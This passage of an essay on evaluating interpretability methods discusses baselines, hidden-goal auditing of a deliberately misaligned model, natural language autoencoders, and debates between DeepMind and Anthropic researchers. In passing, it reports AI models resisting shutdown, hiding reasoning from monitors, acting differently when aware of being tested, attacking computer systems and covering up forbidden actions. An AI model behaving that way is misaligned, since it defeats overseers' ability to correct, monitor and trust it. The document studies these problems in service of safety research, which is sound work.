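Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. A feature that responded mainly to full stops distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, which led the researchers to discover that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. They then applied an ordinary probe to 2.8 million tokens of other text, saw that it responded most to punctuation, and concluded that a baseline could have revealed the same flaw.

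That conclusion is slightly too strong. By then the researchers knew the flaw, and a list of punctuation marks is more informative to someone already looking for a punctuation problem. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments on planted faults, methods that could confirm a known fault often failed to reveal an unknown one. A fair comparison would give the autoencoder to one group and the ordinary probe to another, tell neither about the flaw, and measure how many people find it and how long they take.

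Hidden-goal auditing exercises come close to this design, since one team trains a model to pursue a secret objective and investigators try to discover it. These exercises have produced one of the better recent results for interpretability tools. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. AI agents then investigated a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents that could read the descriptions did better than the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

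The training directly rewards only good reconstruction, not true or readable descriptions, so this success is more informative than the reconstruction score. It doesn't guarantee that any particular description is accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used independent methods to check what the descriptions suggested in the real cases they report from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Different users and different products

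Most participants in the user studies spent seconds or minutes on each case, whereas an interpretability researcher may spend days on one model, run further experiments and ask colleagues to check the results. An explanation that is too complicated for a doctor on a busy shift could still be useful to the researcher. Kaur and colleagues' study of data scientists showed that expertise doesn't guarantee that people will use explanations well, but the participants had only a short session and a single tool.

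The user may also be an AI agent, as in the auditing experiment. An agent can read thousands of descriptions without getting tired, and researchers can easily repeat the test hundreds of times. If agents will do the real audits, testing how well they audit with a tool is close to an application-grounded evaluation, even though Doshi-Velez and Kim had human users in mind. The results would be weak evidence of whether the same tool helps people.

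In other cases, interpretability research produces an intervention rather than an explanation. For example, researchers used a vector to make Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested. They needed to know how the vector changed the model's behaviour, but nobody had to understand the vector itself, so asking people to predict the model's output from it would have been a strange way to evaluate it.

The ranking of methods may also change as models change. Reading Gemini's written reasoning was enough to explain why it resisted shutdown, but this works only while models write down their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6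 Sol. A method that looks inside the model could therefore be worth developing even if it loses to a simple baseline today, because the baseline may stop working. Researchers who make this argument should test it on models that already hide their reasoning. Otherwise, they could use it to defend any method that loses.

### When the aim is discovery

Jack Lindsey, who leads work on interpretability at Anthropic, puts less weight on proxy tasks than DeepMind does. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes Lindsey's approach as starting from an interesting question or a strange behaviour and trying features, probes, steering and anything else until it makes sense. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not especially helpful along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much. The DeepMind team considers Lindsey's group unusually successful at exploratory work.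 Both groups think a finding needs a test at the end, but they disagree about how much a chosen task should guide the research before then.

One reply to the DeepMind post argued that asking how each project will have an impact discourages the curiosity behind the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be used for, least of all within ten years. Another commenter responded that most progress comes from modest improvements, and a third asked whether the same curiosity had helped create the dangers of AI. DeepMind's researchers concede that undirected work may produce the largest breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to pursue it. But they think too many people already do, because researchers enjoy that work most.

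The example of Newton and Darwin is a better argument for letting researchers choose their own questions than for exempting their work from tests. Long before their theories had practical uses, they made predictions that could have turned out to be false. The example is also selective, since few people remember the many researchers who followed their curiosity and found nothing important. How much of the field should be driven by curiosity depends on how likely a breakthrough is, and experiments with probes can't settle that.

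Morcos and Leavitt's standard suits this kind of research better than a comparison with baselines. They ask for a falsifiable hypothesis, and they accept an interpretability method that only suggests the hypothesis if researchers test it in some other way. DeepMind's post also accepts a successful prediction as a proxy task when the aim is understanding. *Position*, the 2026 survey of explainability papers, exempts work aimed at scientific understanding from its main demands. That exemption is reasonable if it covers only usefulness, because a paper about how a network works doesn't have to help a doctor or beat a linear probe, but its claims still have to be true.

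In the recent essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in a well-known image network, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in very large models directly. In an image network with a better architecture, Cammarata judges 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer to be easily interpretable. No steering benchmark could confirm or refute this. If Cammarata is right, sparse autoencoders were designed to separate features that were mostly separate already, regardless of how well they score on AxBench. But "easily interpretable" is one researcher's judgement, which a human-grounded test such as the two-photo task could check.

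Anthropic's practice has moved some way towards DeepMind's position. Its interpretability team used to focus mainly on a complete account of how neural networks work. Lindsey writes that over the past year it has shifted to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research on how models think and generalise. The reasons are mostly practical. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and someone has to find out why. The team still develops methods. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its computation, which beat two earlier versions on their tests. Comparing tools within one family helps people choose among them, but it can't show whether any of them beats a plain probe. Sparse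 autoencoders are also still in use, and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in another edition of *Circuits Updates*, call them a valuable tool.

Researchers who choose useful problems still have to measure whether their method solves them better than a simpler one would. An investigation of a single incident has no known correct answer and no large test set, so it can't produce a score like those in AxBench. Investigators can still predict what should happen if their explanation is right, and then test that prediction. DeepMind's researchers did this with Gemini when they rewrote the instruction about shutdown and checked whether the model complied.
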